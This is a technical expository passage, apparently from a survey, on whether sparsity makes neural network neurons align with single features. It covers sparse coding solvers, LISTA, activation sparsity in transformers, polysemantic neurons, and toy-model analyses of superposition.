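- When they supplied the true codes as training targets, an encoder with an extra hidden layer of 1,024 neurons scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder.
- When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the best method in the end was to start from the autoencoder's codes and optimise them separately for each input.
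- When each method had to learn both dictionary and codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest, while the extra hidden layer brought only a slight advantage.

Sparse coding led by more in the settings where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. In a larger test with 1,000 sources and 200 dimensions, again with the true codes as targets, the one-pass encoder fell slightly further behind the encoders with a hidden layer.

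Better inference did not always give units that were easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each with a dictionary of 16,896 elements. For 500 features per method, one copy of GPT-4o described each feature from the words that activated it most, and another copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The median score for these predictions, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.6 for both the one-pass autoencoder and the LCA solver, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer.

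The tie between LCA and the autoencoder is weak evidence either way, because O'Neill and colleagues think they probably trained LCA poorly, and its reconstruction error was the highest of the three. They leave the hidden layer's lead as an open question. Still, these results give some reason to doubt that accurate inference produces interpretable units more or less automatically.

Edge-like elements do not depend on a solver either, as Bell and Sejnowski's filters suggested. Vafaii and colleagues trained a feedforward encoder on natural image patches, with a linear decoder and a penalty on activity that followed from their probabilistic model. The network learned elements like Gabor functions, whereas a standard version with Gaussian codes learned principal components. However, their network was trained to reconstruct the patches. A hidden layer in a classifier computes its activations without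 a search and isn't trained to reconstruct its input.

### Networks that imitate a solver

The computation required for inference was a practical problem long before anyone used sparse autoencoders on language models. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2010), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, attribute the limited use of sparse coding in object recognition to this problem. One remedy was to train a feedforward encoder to predict the solver's codes. In its simplest form, the encoder was a linear transform followed by a sigmoid and an adjustable gain for each unit. According to a page from LeCun's group at NYU, this encoder generally doesn't predict sparse codes.

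Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, therefore gave the encoder the structure of the solver. Their best-known version is LISTA, for "learned ISTA", and it runs a small, fixed number of rounds of

z ← h(Ex + Sz)

Here z is the current estimate of the code, E computes the drive from the input, S carries the inhibition between units, and h is the threshold function. The dictionary determines E and S in ISTA, while in LISTA training adjusts them so that the final estimate comes close to the solver's answer. Writing out each round as a layer gives what looks like an ordinary multilayer network, so people call it an *unrolled* solver.

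Gregor and LeCun report that a related version, modelled on a different solver, needed a tenth of that solver's computation to reach the same approximation error. They say their design performs a kind of approximate explaining away, which earlier predictors did not. In the three-element example, the second round was enough to silence units 1 and 2, although unit 3 took longer to settle. Moreau and Bruna (2016) suggest that the savings may come from exploiting the structure of a particular problem and the inputs that actually occur. ISTA and its accelerated relative FISTA use neither, although they are optimal among general methods of their type.

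This is a good reply to the claim that feedforward networks can't do sparse inference at all. O'Neill and colleagues accept it. Their theorem rules out a single pass, but they say several layers or iterations can approach optimal recovery. A deep classifier might conceivably do something similar.

But LISTA differs from an ordinary classifier in ways that help it infer sparse codes. It is trained to output sparse codes rather than labels, and every round receives the original input again. Every round also uses the same units, so the matrix S can make each unit inhibit its competitors, whereas a classifier has different neurons in each layer. If a stack of layers in a classifier did carry out sparse inference, the clean code would appear at the end of the stack. Neurons in the earlier layers would presumably hold something closer to round 1 of the example, where three units respond to one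 pattern.

### Dictionaries and encoders in image classification

Sparse coding also worked well as a first stage for image classifiers. If this success were due to its learned elements, that would suggest that classification benefits from units that stand for the right features. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested this by pairing different dictionaries with different encoders.

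For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they built dictionaries of 1,600 elements for patches of 6 × 6 pixels. They used sparse coding for some dictionaries and simpler methods for others, including copying random patches from the photographs. They encoded new patches with either a sparse coding solver or a *soft threshold*, which subtracts a constant from the inner product of the patch with each dictionary element and sets negative results to zero. The soft threshold is one ReLU pass with the dictionary elements as weights. With both encoders, they kept positive and negative responses in separate outputs. They then averaged the codes over each quarter of the image and trained a linear classifier on the averages to predict the photograph's class.

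| Source of the dictionary | Accuracy with solver | Accuracy with soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Clustering (one active element per patch) | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |

These are cross-validation results with the best settings for each combination. The clustering dictionary reached only 71.4% with its own encoder, which allows one active element per patch. With the sparse coding solver as the encoder, it did as well as a dictionary learned by sparse coding. Coates and Ng conclude that sparse coding's strength lay mainly in the encoder, and that on this dataset a soft threshold could replace even that encoder.

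Results were similar on NORB, a set of stereo images of objects in clutter. Random patches with the solver reached 95.0%, compared with 94.1% for the learned dictionary. Random patches with a soft threshold reached 93.6% and took one hour of computing instead of more than seven.

The solver gave higher accuracy when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per class, the sparse coding dictionary reached 72.6% with the solver and 67.7% with the soft threshold. Coates and Ng then let the threshold vary so that exactly 20 outputs were active for each input, which raised the soft threshold's accuracy to 70.1%. This restores a crude form of competition, since whether a unit is active depends on how strongly the others respond. On CIFAR-10, the two encoders were essentially equal with many labels, but the solver was more accurate with fewer.

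The lack of inference seems to do little harm to the accuracy of networks trained on plenty of labelled data. This weakens the argument from sparse coding, because a linear classifier that uses thousands of outputs can succeed whether or not any one of them represents a single feature. Patches copied at random from photographs did nearly as well as learned elements, though there is no particular reason to think such patches are features. Sparse coding's classification results therefore give little reason to think that a classifier's loss would reward neuron alignment.

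## Neurons that fire rarely but respond to unrelated things

Sparse activity in a hidden layer doesn't imply that each neuron means one thing, whatever computation produced the sparsity. The transfer argument depends on this inference, and a layer of 100 neurons is enough to show why it fails. The two senses of activation sparsity first need separate names.

### Four quantities called sparsity

Imagine recording a layer's activations in a grid, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron.

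| Kind | What is rare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature sparsity | The feature, in the data | Snouts appear in 2% of photographs |
| Population sparsity | Nonzero entries in a row | A photograph activates 5 of 100 neurons |
| Lifetime sparsity | Nonzero entries in a column | A neuron is active for 5 of 100 photographs |
| Weight sparsity | Nonzero connections | A neuron has 3 incoming weights instead of 3,000 |

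Population and lifetime sparsity are equal when averaged over the whole grid, because both count the same entries. But activity can be sparse for every photograph without being sparse for every neuron, and vice versa. If the same 5 neurons out of 100 fired for every photograph, each photograph would activate only 5% of the neurons, but those 5 would always be active and the other 95 would never fire. If all 100 neurons fired together on 5% of photographs, each neuron would rarely be active, but those photographs would activate the entire layer.

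Weight sparsity describes how neurons are connected and doesn't determine what a neuron responds to either. A neuron with only two incoming weights, from a snout detector and a wheel detector, can respond to both snouts and wheels, while a neuron with thousands of incoming weights may respond to a single pattern.

Feature sparsity is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing the features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, used sparse coding to fit dictionaries to activations and estimated how many dictionary elements each activation vector needed. On synthetic data, their two best measures came close to the true number of active features when that number was below about 20. They then applied one of these measures to the word embeddings of several small language models and got values far below those for random Gaussian vectors, as expected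 if each embedding combines a few features. Since embeddings have no privileged basis, features can evidently be sparse in a space where no neuron represents any of them.

### A thousand items on a hundred neurons

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each input contains one of 1,000 unrelated items, such as a spaniel, a teapot or the word "Tuesday". All items are equally common, and each activates a fixed set of 5 neurons chosen at random.

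Every input then activates 5% of the neurons, and an average neuron is active on 5% of inputs, so the layer is sparse in both the population and the lifetime sense. But the 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 assignments are spread over 100 neurons, so an average neuron responds to 50 items. These items have nothing in common because they were assigned to the neuron at random.

Widening the layer at the same activity rate would not reduce the average number of items each neuron responds to. With 2,000 neurons and 100 chosen at random for each item, every input still activates 5% of the layer, and an average neuron still responds to 50 items. This average is the activity rate multiplied by the number of items, whatever the width. At 5%, an average neuron responds to 1 item if there are 20 in the world and 50,000 if there are a million.

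A perfectly aligned layer can have the same activity rate. Suppose 1,000 neurons each represent one feature, and each feature is present in 5% of inputs. On average, an input again activates 5% of the neurons. The 5% figure alone cannot distinguish this layer from one in which every neuron responds to 50 unrelated features.

### What sparsity does give

The 1,000 items remain easy to tell apart. Each of the 5 neurons that respond to one item has a 5% chance of also responding to another, so two items share 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 neurons on average. About 77% of pairs share none, 21% share one, and 2% share two. About one pair in 1,700 shares three or more. If each item used 50 neurons instead of 5, two items would share 25 on average.

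A neuron in the next layer can easily detect the spaniel by giving each of the spaniel's 5 neurons a weight of 1 and having a bias of −4. For the spaniel, the ReLU outputs 5 − 4 = 1. Any other item activates at most 4 of those neurons, so the ReLU outputs 0, unless the item has exactly the same 5 neurons as the spaniel. The chance that any two of the 1,000 items share all 5 neurons is below 1%.

The detectors also work when a few items appear together. Suppose a neuron shared by two items is active when either or both are present. With two items in the input, a detector for an absent item responds by mistake in about 0.3% of cases. With ten items, about 40 of the 100 neurons are active, and the detectors for roughly nine absent items respond along with those for the ten real ones. Low interference therefore depends on having both few neurons per item and few items per input. *Towards Monosemanticity*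 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about superposition, comparing it to compressed sensing, where sparsity makes it possible to work out which combination of features produced a pattern.

The next layer can combine many neurons at once, so it has little need for aligned ones. A person who inspects one neuron at a time learns much less, because seeing a neuron fire in this layer only narrows the possibilities from 1,000 items to about 50 unrelated ones.

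### How sparse ordinary transformers are

Most current language models are *transformers*. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which moves information between words, and a feedforward network with one wide hidden layer. Activity in these hidden layers becomes sparse even when nobody designs it to be. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) studied T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier, both with ReLU neurons. On average, an input made only 3.0% of the hidden activations nonzero in the base version of T5 and 6.3% in ViT. Before training, the figure for T5 was about 50%, because random weights give roughly as many positive sums as negative ones.

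Li and colleagues also checked lifetime sparsity, in case a few neurons were always active and the rest never were. In the first layer of T5, about 93.5% of neurons were active less than 10% of the time, a few were active about half the time, and none were permanently silent. The other layers looked similar. So T5 is sparse in both senses, much like the 100-neuron layer.

Li and colleagues' experiments on what causes sparsity matter more for the transfer argument. If activity were sparse because neurons had specialised in meaningful features, it should become dense when the data contain none. They replaced all the labels in ViT's training set with random ones, but fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. The same was true when they replaced the photographs with random pixels. Finally, they made both images and labels random and never showed the network the same pair twice,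 so there was nothing to learn. The first four layers became even sparser than in normal training, while some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still well below the initial 50%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training process itself. They prove for a simplified network that, at the start of training, the gradient on average pushes down any positive activation. Roughly speaking, the outgoing weights are still random, so an active neuron mostly adds noise to the output, and reducing its activity reduces that noise. The proof doesn't cover later training. The random-data experiments show that a network can become sparse with no features to find, though they don't show that T5's neurons are meaningless.

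Later language models mostly replace the ReLU with smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero, so counting zeros no longer works. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many of the smallest activations they could set to zero while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. In the pretrained Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, they could remove about 44% to 74% of hidden activations. This share tended to rise with model size, from 50% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 74% in the largest, and it also varied by task. These figures are not directly comparable with those for T5, because a model may not need an activation even when it isn't zero.

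Some measured sparsity may come from neurons that do nothing. *Stochastic activations*, a 2025 paper on language models that use different nonlinearities during training and inference, reports that a large fraction of the incoming weight vectors in one feedforward layer had shrunk almost to zero, and calls the corresponding neurons dead. Dead neurons make a layer look sparser without making the other neurons more selective.

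Neuron activity and feature sparsity can follow different patterns across layers. Li and colleagues found that a larger share of neurons was active in the first few and last few layers than in those between. Deng and colleagues found the reverse for features in BERT, another transformer, where the first and last layers needed the fewest dictionary elements. The comparison is loose because the models and the places measured differ, but it is a reason not to use one measure as a proxy for the other.

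### What the neurons respond to

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and described one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also report that neurons stayed polysemantic in experiments that forced activity to be sparse during training, even when only one neuron was active at a time.

The problem also doesn't seem confined to tiny models. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) call polysemanticity widespread in large language models. Their system sorts what activates a neuron into groups by meaning and refines an explanation of each group. These explanations tracked the neuron's activity better than explanations produced in a single pass.

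A neuron with seemingly unrelated triggers might have a single meaning that people fail to recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that networks may use concepts for which humans have no words. This possibility doesn't apply to the 100-neuron example, where the assignments are random by construction. It is hard to rule out for a real neuron, but it also weakens the original argument, because people hope sparse coding will produce neurons whose meanings they can recognise.

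A list of polysemantic neurons doesn't show how features in general relate to neurons. Neel Nanda tried to measure this in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), which replicates work by Bricken and colleagues. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 dictionary elements on the 2,048 hidden neurons of another one-layer language model. Each element is a direction in activation space, given by 2,048 weights, one per neuron. Nanda squared each element's weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest few.

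About 4% of the directions were well explained by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were dense, with weight spread over many neurons. The test for sparsity was lenient, since a direction counted as dense only if the ten neurons with the largest weights together accounted for less than 35% of its squared weight. Nanda had expected the opposite result, partly because each input activates only a small share of the neurons, which should make single neurons or small clusters useful dictionary elements.

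The neuron axes were still a privileged basis for the layer, even though most of its learned features did not lie on them. After an arbitrary rotation, a direction's weights would look normally distributed. Nanda found clearly higher kurtosis for almost all the directions, meaning that a few weights stood out from the rest.

The percentages are rough, partly because they leave out about 60% of the dictionary, elements that were almost never active and that Nanda could not interpret. A bug also meant that the lengths of the directions were not held fixed. Nanda could not rule out that the autoencoder adds noise and that the true features involve fewer neurons. He did not study whether sparser directions were easier to interpret, though in a quick look six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable, as did some of the dense ones. Even if noise explains part of the 92%, sparse activity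 in this model had not produced a dictionary made up mostly of single neurons.

### Few neurons for a task

More recent evidence is more favorable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", not "the parents is"), and found that about 200 hidden neurons were enough. Fixing all the others at their average activations left the model's preference for the right verb nearly intact, while fixing the 200 instead nearly eliminated it. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better.

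Some of the neurons also had clear roles. Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Changing the strength of a single neuron, which they associate with saying a capital, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

This is good evidence that single neurons can be useful for analysing a model's behaviour and shouldn't be dismissed as uninterpretable. But it concerns only how many neurons matter for one task, and each of those neurons could matter for many other tasks too. The 100-neuron layer would pass a similar test. If the 95 neurons not used to represent the spaniel were fixed at their average activations, the spaniel detector would still respond correctly, even though each of the other 5 neurons also responds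 to dozens of other things. Showing alignment would require checking what the same neurons respond to across a wide range of text.

### Sparse cells in the medial temporal lobe

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with the *grandmother cell*, a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The best-known candidates come from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. Researchers have recorded from single neurons there in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Some neurons responded to only a few of the pictures, such as different photographs of one actress.

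A neuron that responds to only one item in a recording session is not necessarily a grandmother cell, which responds to a single person or thing, because a session can include only a small sample of what a person knows. Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 people and things, a neuron responds to 50 of them, and the session includes 100 chosen at random. The neuron has about a 60% chance of responding to none of the 100, a 31% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 9% chance of responding to two or more. Among neurons like this that respond to anything in the session, more than three quarters would seem to have a single meaning, although each responds to 50 things. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried distinguish sparse coding from grandmother-cell coding in the title of their 2008 article, *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

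Researchers can test a neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs, so small samples are less of a problem. But they can still easily conclude, wrongly, that a neuron responds to only one thing if they look only at the few inputs that activate it most strongly, because it may respond more weakly to something else.

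## Why sparse features share neurons when a layer is narrow

A layer can give every feature its own neuron only if it has at least as many neurons as features. When features outnumber neurons and each feature is rare, a task-trained network can have a lower loss if features share neurons.

### Two ways to measure width

A layer is overcomplete when it has more units than input dimensions, but alignment depends on the number of units per feature, which can be a very different ratio. Földiák's network had only one unit for every four input dimensions, but it had one for every line in its data.

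Transformers may have more features than neurons. The hidden layer of a transformer's feedforward network, often called an MLP layer, commonly has four neurons for each dimension of its input. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers has 3,072 neurons for 768 dimensions. If each of the roughly 50,000 entries in the model's vocabulary counted as one feature, the layer would have one neuron for about every 16 features. Nobody knows the true number of features, but Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). There could be a great many features that rare.

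The input can carry more than 768 features even though it has only 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. The input may therefore already carry thousands of overlapping features, and a layer with four neurons per input dimension could still have fewer neurons than features.

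The smallest possible example of a layer that is too narrow shows whether dropping a feature or sharing a neuron gives the lower error.

### Two features in one hidden unit

Suppose two independent features are each present with probability p. A present feature has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and an absent one has the value 0. One linear hidden unit computes h, a weighted sum of the two values x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU outputs estimate x₁ and x₂ from h. The two features are equally important, so the loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

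The first option is to keep one feature and drop the other. The unit computes h = x₁, so the first output is exact. The second output is always p/2, the average value of the second feature. The expected loss is therefore the second feature's variance, which is its mean square minus its squared mean, or p/3 − p²/4.

The second option is to store the features with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.6, then h is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, h is negative and both outputs are again correct. Errors arise only when both features are present. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so both fall short by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two such values is 1/6. There are two outputs,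 and both features are present with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

| Probability p of each feature | Cost of keeping one feature | Cost of sharing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing gives a lower loss than keeping only one feature whenever p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature occurs, whereas sharing causes one only when both features occur together. Sharing therefore helps more when features are rarer, and at p = 0.01 the loss from keeping only one feature is about 99 times as large. The transfer argument requires sparsity to separate features onto different units, but here *feature* sparsity leads them to share one.

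The exact threshold depends on the set-up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* analyses a version in which features are either 0 or 1 and the dropped feature is always guessed to be 0. In that version, sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 1/2. If the guess is the feature's average instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. Adjusting the weights and biases could shift these thresholds a little, but in every version sharing is better once the features are rare enough.

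A third option is to add the features with equal weights and have each output return half of their total. This blend also has a loss of exactly p/3 − p²/4. The survey reports that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, found a "confused feature" regime of this kind when features are common and both are important. His version has no biases, so a network that drops a feature cannot output that feature's average, and the blend has the lower loss.

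Now suppose the two features may not be independent. When one is present, the other is present with probability c, and they coincide at least as often as they would by chance. Opposite signs then give a loss of pc/3, while the blend gives p/3 − pc/4, so opposite signs are better when c is below 4/7, regardless of p. Similarly, p dropped out of the comparison between an aligned code and a rotated one under an L1 penalty.

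If two features never occur together, they can share a neuron without interfering with each other. The best candidates for sharing are therefore features that rarely occur together, and these are often unrelated. This may partly explain why polysemantic neurons respond to such strange mixtures as academic citations and Korean text.

Whether two features share a unit also depends on their importance, since the loss may weight errors in one more heavily than errors in the other. If the second feature counts I times as much as the first, with I at most 1, sharing a unit gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). When I is 0.1, this threshold is 0.16, so even a minor feature can share an important feature's unit if both are rare.

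Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size to see whether gradient descent would find these solutions. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. Depending on the setting, the second feature went unrepresented, shared the unit with the first, or had the unit to itself. The outcomes changed sharply from one to another, both in the trained networks and in formulas for the loss of each solution.

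Sharing works here only because the outputs are nonlinear. With features that are 0 or 1, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that the best linear readout of h explains just half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains nearly all of it as p approaches zero. An ordinary network has a nonlinearity after nearly every hidden layer, so it can use such codes. A researcher who tests this unit with a linear probe could wrongly conclude that it barely represents either feature.

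### Toy networks with several neurons

A single unit has only one axis, so it can't show how features are arranged across neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with five features of differing importance and two linear hidden units. When all features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Because the hidden layer is linear, this experiment demonstrates superposition but can't show whether features tend to align with neurons.

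To study neurons, they applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden ReLU makes it harder to store features with opposite signs. As described earlier, networks with hidden biases avoided this problem by keeping their neurons in the positive range. The version above has no hidden biases, but a network with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many features.

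Elhage and colleagues used a small network, with 10 features and 5 neurons. Each feature counted for three quarters as much as the one before it. For each level of feature sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

As the features became rarer, the best networks went from monosemantic neurons to polysemantic ones, with a range in between where one network contained both. When each feature was present in 5% to 8% of inputs, the best network stored eight features in its five neurons. At 4% or below, features corresponded to pairs of neurons rather than to single neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for every feature to have its own.

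Suppose one feature activates neurons A and B, and another activates B and C. When only the first feature is present, its output receives input from both A and B, while the second feature's output receives input only from B. The second output therefore gets half as much input, and a negative bias can remove most or all of it. The bias also removes weak values of features that are present, but this loss is worthwhile when the alternative is to drop features altogether.

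### Computing with shared neurons

Reconstructing the input is a strange task for a ReLU layer, because a linear layer would do at least as well. Elhage and colleagues call this a significant mark against the model, since the trained network uses the hidden ReLU only when it has no alternative. They therefore gave a second network a task that needs the nonlinearity, which was to output the absolute value of each feature. Each present feature had a value between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

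In one experiment, networks with 40 neurons were trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before. Forty neurons are enough to compute 20 absolute values without sharing. The first 20 features account for almost 99% of the total importance, so a network that ignored the other 80 would lose very little. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. When features were rare enough, the neurons became polysemantic anyway, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than separate neurons could handle.

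At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons were pure and a few were highly polysemantic. Neurons for the most important features tended to be pure. Many others had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights. Nearly all the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would contain the primary feature, and the secondary features would appear only at lower activations. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

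One network shared neurons unequally between features. A typical shared neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and its outgoing weights are ½ to the first output and 2 to the second.

- If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is absent, the neuron's activation is ½. It adds 1 to the second output, which is correct, and only ¼ to the first.
- If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is absent, its activation is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, but 4 to the second, which should be 0.

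A second neuron corrects the large error by strongly inhibiting the second output in that situation. This pushes the output's weighted sum below zero, so the ReLU returns zero, which is the correct answer. Sharing therefore depends on the combined effect of two neurons, and neither is easy to interpret on its own.

These networks are good evidence that a network can reach a lower loss when its neurons align less closely with features, even when the layer has a privileged basis and the task needs its nonlinearity. They are weaker evidence about large models. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much generalises. They expect superposition and the contrast between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but are much less sure about the geometric patterns, which they suspect are partly specific to the toy model. The best of 1,000 runs shows which solution minimises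 the loss, not necessarily what a typical run learns, though typical runs were often similar. The features were independent in most of the experiments, and the loss was always a squared error, whereas classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy.

### How a network divides its dimensions

The toy networks give some features a dimension of their own, make others share, and ignore the rest. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain this pattern as the division of a limited budget. They define the *capacity* of feature i as

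Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction in the hidden layer and the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features stored with opposite signs have a capacity of ½ each, and five in a pentagon have ⅖ each. The capacities of all the features together can't exceed the number of dimensions.

The best way to divide capacity among features depends on how much giving a feature a little more would reduce the loss. If returns diminish, the loss is lowest when several features each get part of a dimension, divided so that a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for any of them. If returns increase, each feature should get either a full dimension or nothing, so no features share.

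Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a network that has to predict one number, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². Here xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. The network squares its hidden units and adds them up, with fewer units than features. This is closer to a real task than the autoencoders are, since the network doesn't have to reconstruct anything. For independent features with an average of zero and a variance of one, the expected loss is

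(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first term is the error from giving features the wrong strength, and the second is the error from overlap. The kurtosis k multiplies only the first term. When k is large, neglecting a feature adds more error than letting it overlap with others.

Sharing can lower the loss only if the kurtosis k is above 3, its value for a normal distribution. With six equally important features and three units, each feature gets half a dimension if k is above 3. If k is below 3, the network should represent three features fully and ignore the other three.

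Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, its kurtosis k is 1.8/p, so sharing can help whenever p is below 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 from the one-unit example, although the two models are quite different. The formulas also give the range of importance over which features share. This range starts at about 12% of the importance needed for a full dimension when p = 0.1, and at about 1% when p = 0.01. As features become rarer, fewer are ignored and more share.

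Capacity describes dimensions, though, which need not correspond to individual neurons. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged. It also leaves this network's output unchanged, because the sum of the squared units is the squared length of the hidden vector. A feature with a capacity of 1 could therefore still be spread over every neuron in the layer, so full capacity doesn't guarantee alignment. The account only explains when features must overlap, and hence when alignment becomes impossible.

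### How much sharing can gain

Several theoretical papers from 2026 put limits on these effects. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, study a network much like the first toy model, with d hidden dimensions and equally important features, but with an odd power, such as the cube, in place of the output ReLU. They measure how far the network can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero.

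If the feature directions don't overlap, the reduction is at most proportional to pd. Overlap can make it proportional to pdᵐ when the output function is the m-th power, there are more than dᵐ features, and each feature's probability p is below about 1/dᵐ. With d = 10 and m = 3, each feature must occur in less than about one input in a thousand, and the advantage is roughly 100 times, though this figure isn't exact because the proof leaves out constant factors. Overlap gives no advantage with linear outputs. For well-behaved feature values, the reduction also can't exceed a constant multiple of d, so most of the advantage has to disappear as features become common.

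In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) instead ask when a single ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are present. They illustrate the problem with colours, representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so no readout can distinguish them. But if at most two of the three primaries may be present, each point in the plane represents only one colour.

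For d neurons and n features that are either on or off, suitable feature directions provably allow a correct readout with high probability when the average number of active features is up to the order of d/log n. If the readout has to be right for every possible combination, the limit on active features for the best-spread directions is on the order of √d, or about 32 for a layer with 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants. In both cases, there can be many more features than neurons, as long as few features are active at once. The next layer needs only one weighted sum and one ReLU per feature, so it has little need for aligned neurons.

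Some features may also share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls this *structural* interference and distinguishes it from *incidental* interference, where a network packs unrelated features together to save space. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because they almost never come up together, while the days of the week might share them because the network needs to represent their cyclic order. A neuron that responds to several weekdays isn't polysemantic in the same sense as one that responds to marine biology and algebra, and separating the days could make the representation harder to understand.

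### Widening the layer

Adding neurons helps in toy models, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a definition of "feature" in mind that assumes it would work, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks with more neurons have more monosemantic neurons (those with a single meaning), but that the fraction of neurons that are monosemantic is highest when there is one neuron per feature.

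An L1 penalty can remove superposition from the narrow toy models, but it raises the loss. In a wide layer, however, it can entrench the accidental sharing of neurons that random starting weights cause. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls this sharing *incidental polysemanticity*.

The simplest demonstration uses a linear hidden layer with an L1 penalty on its activations and ReLU outputs that reconstruct the input. Each input contains only one feature. Every feature starts with small random weights onto all the neurons. If we ignore the other features for a moment and leave out constant factors, each weight wₖ of a feature changes at the rate

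(1 − |w|²) wₖ − λ sign(wₖ)

The first part comes from the reconstruction error and makes every weight grow in proportion to its current size until the vector w has length one. The second part comes from the penalty and shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |w|²) therefore grow, while smaller ones shrink to zero. This threshold rises as w approaches length one. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.04 when the squared length is 0.75 and 0.2 when the squared length is 0.95. More weights fall below the threshold as it rises, until only the largest is left.

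This winner-take-all process puts each feature on a single axis, as the transfer argument predicts. But the winner is mostly whichever neuron had the largest starting weight for that feature. With m neurons, two features have a 1 in m chance of having their largest starting weights on the same neuron.

The signs of their two weights determine what happens next. If the signs are the same, each feature activates the other's output, and this error drives the weaker feature off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, each feature only pushes the other's output below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no reconstruction error to separate them. The penalty doesn't separate them either, because moving one feature to an empty neuron would leave the total size of the activations unchanged. Both features therefore stay on the neuron, making it permanently polysemantic.

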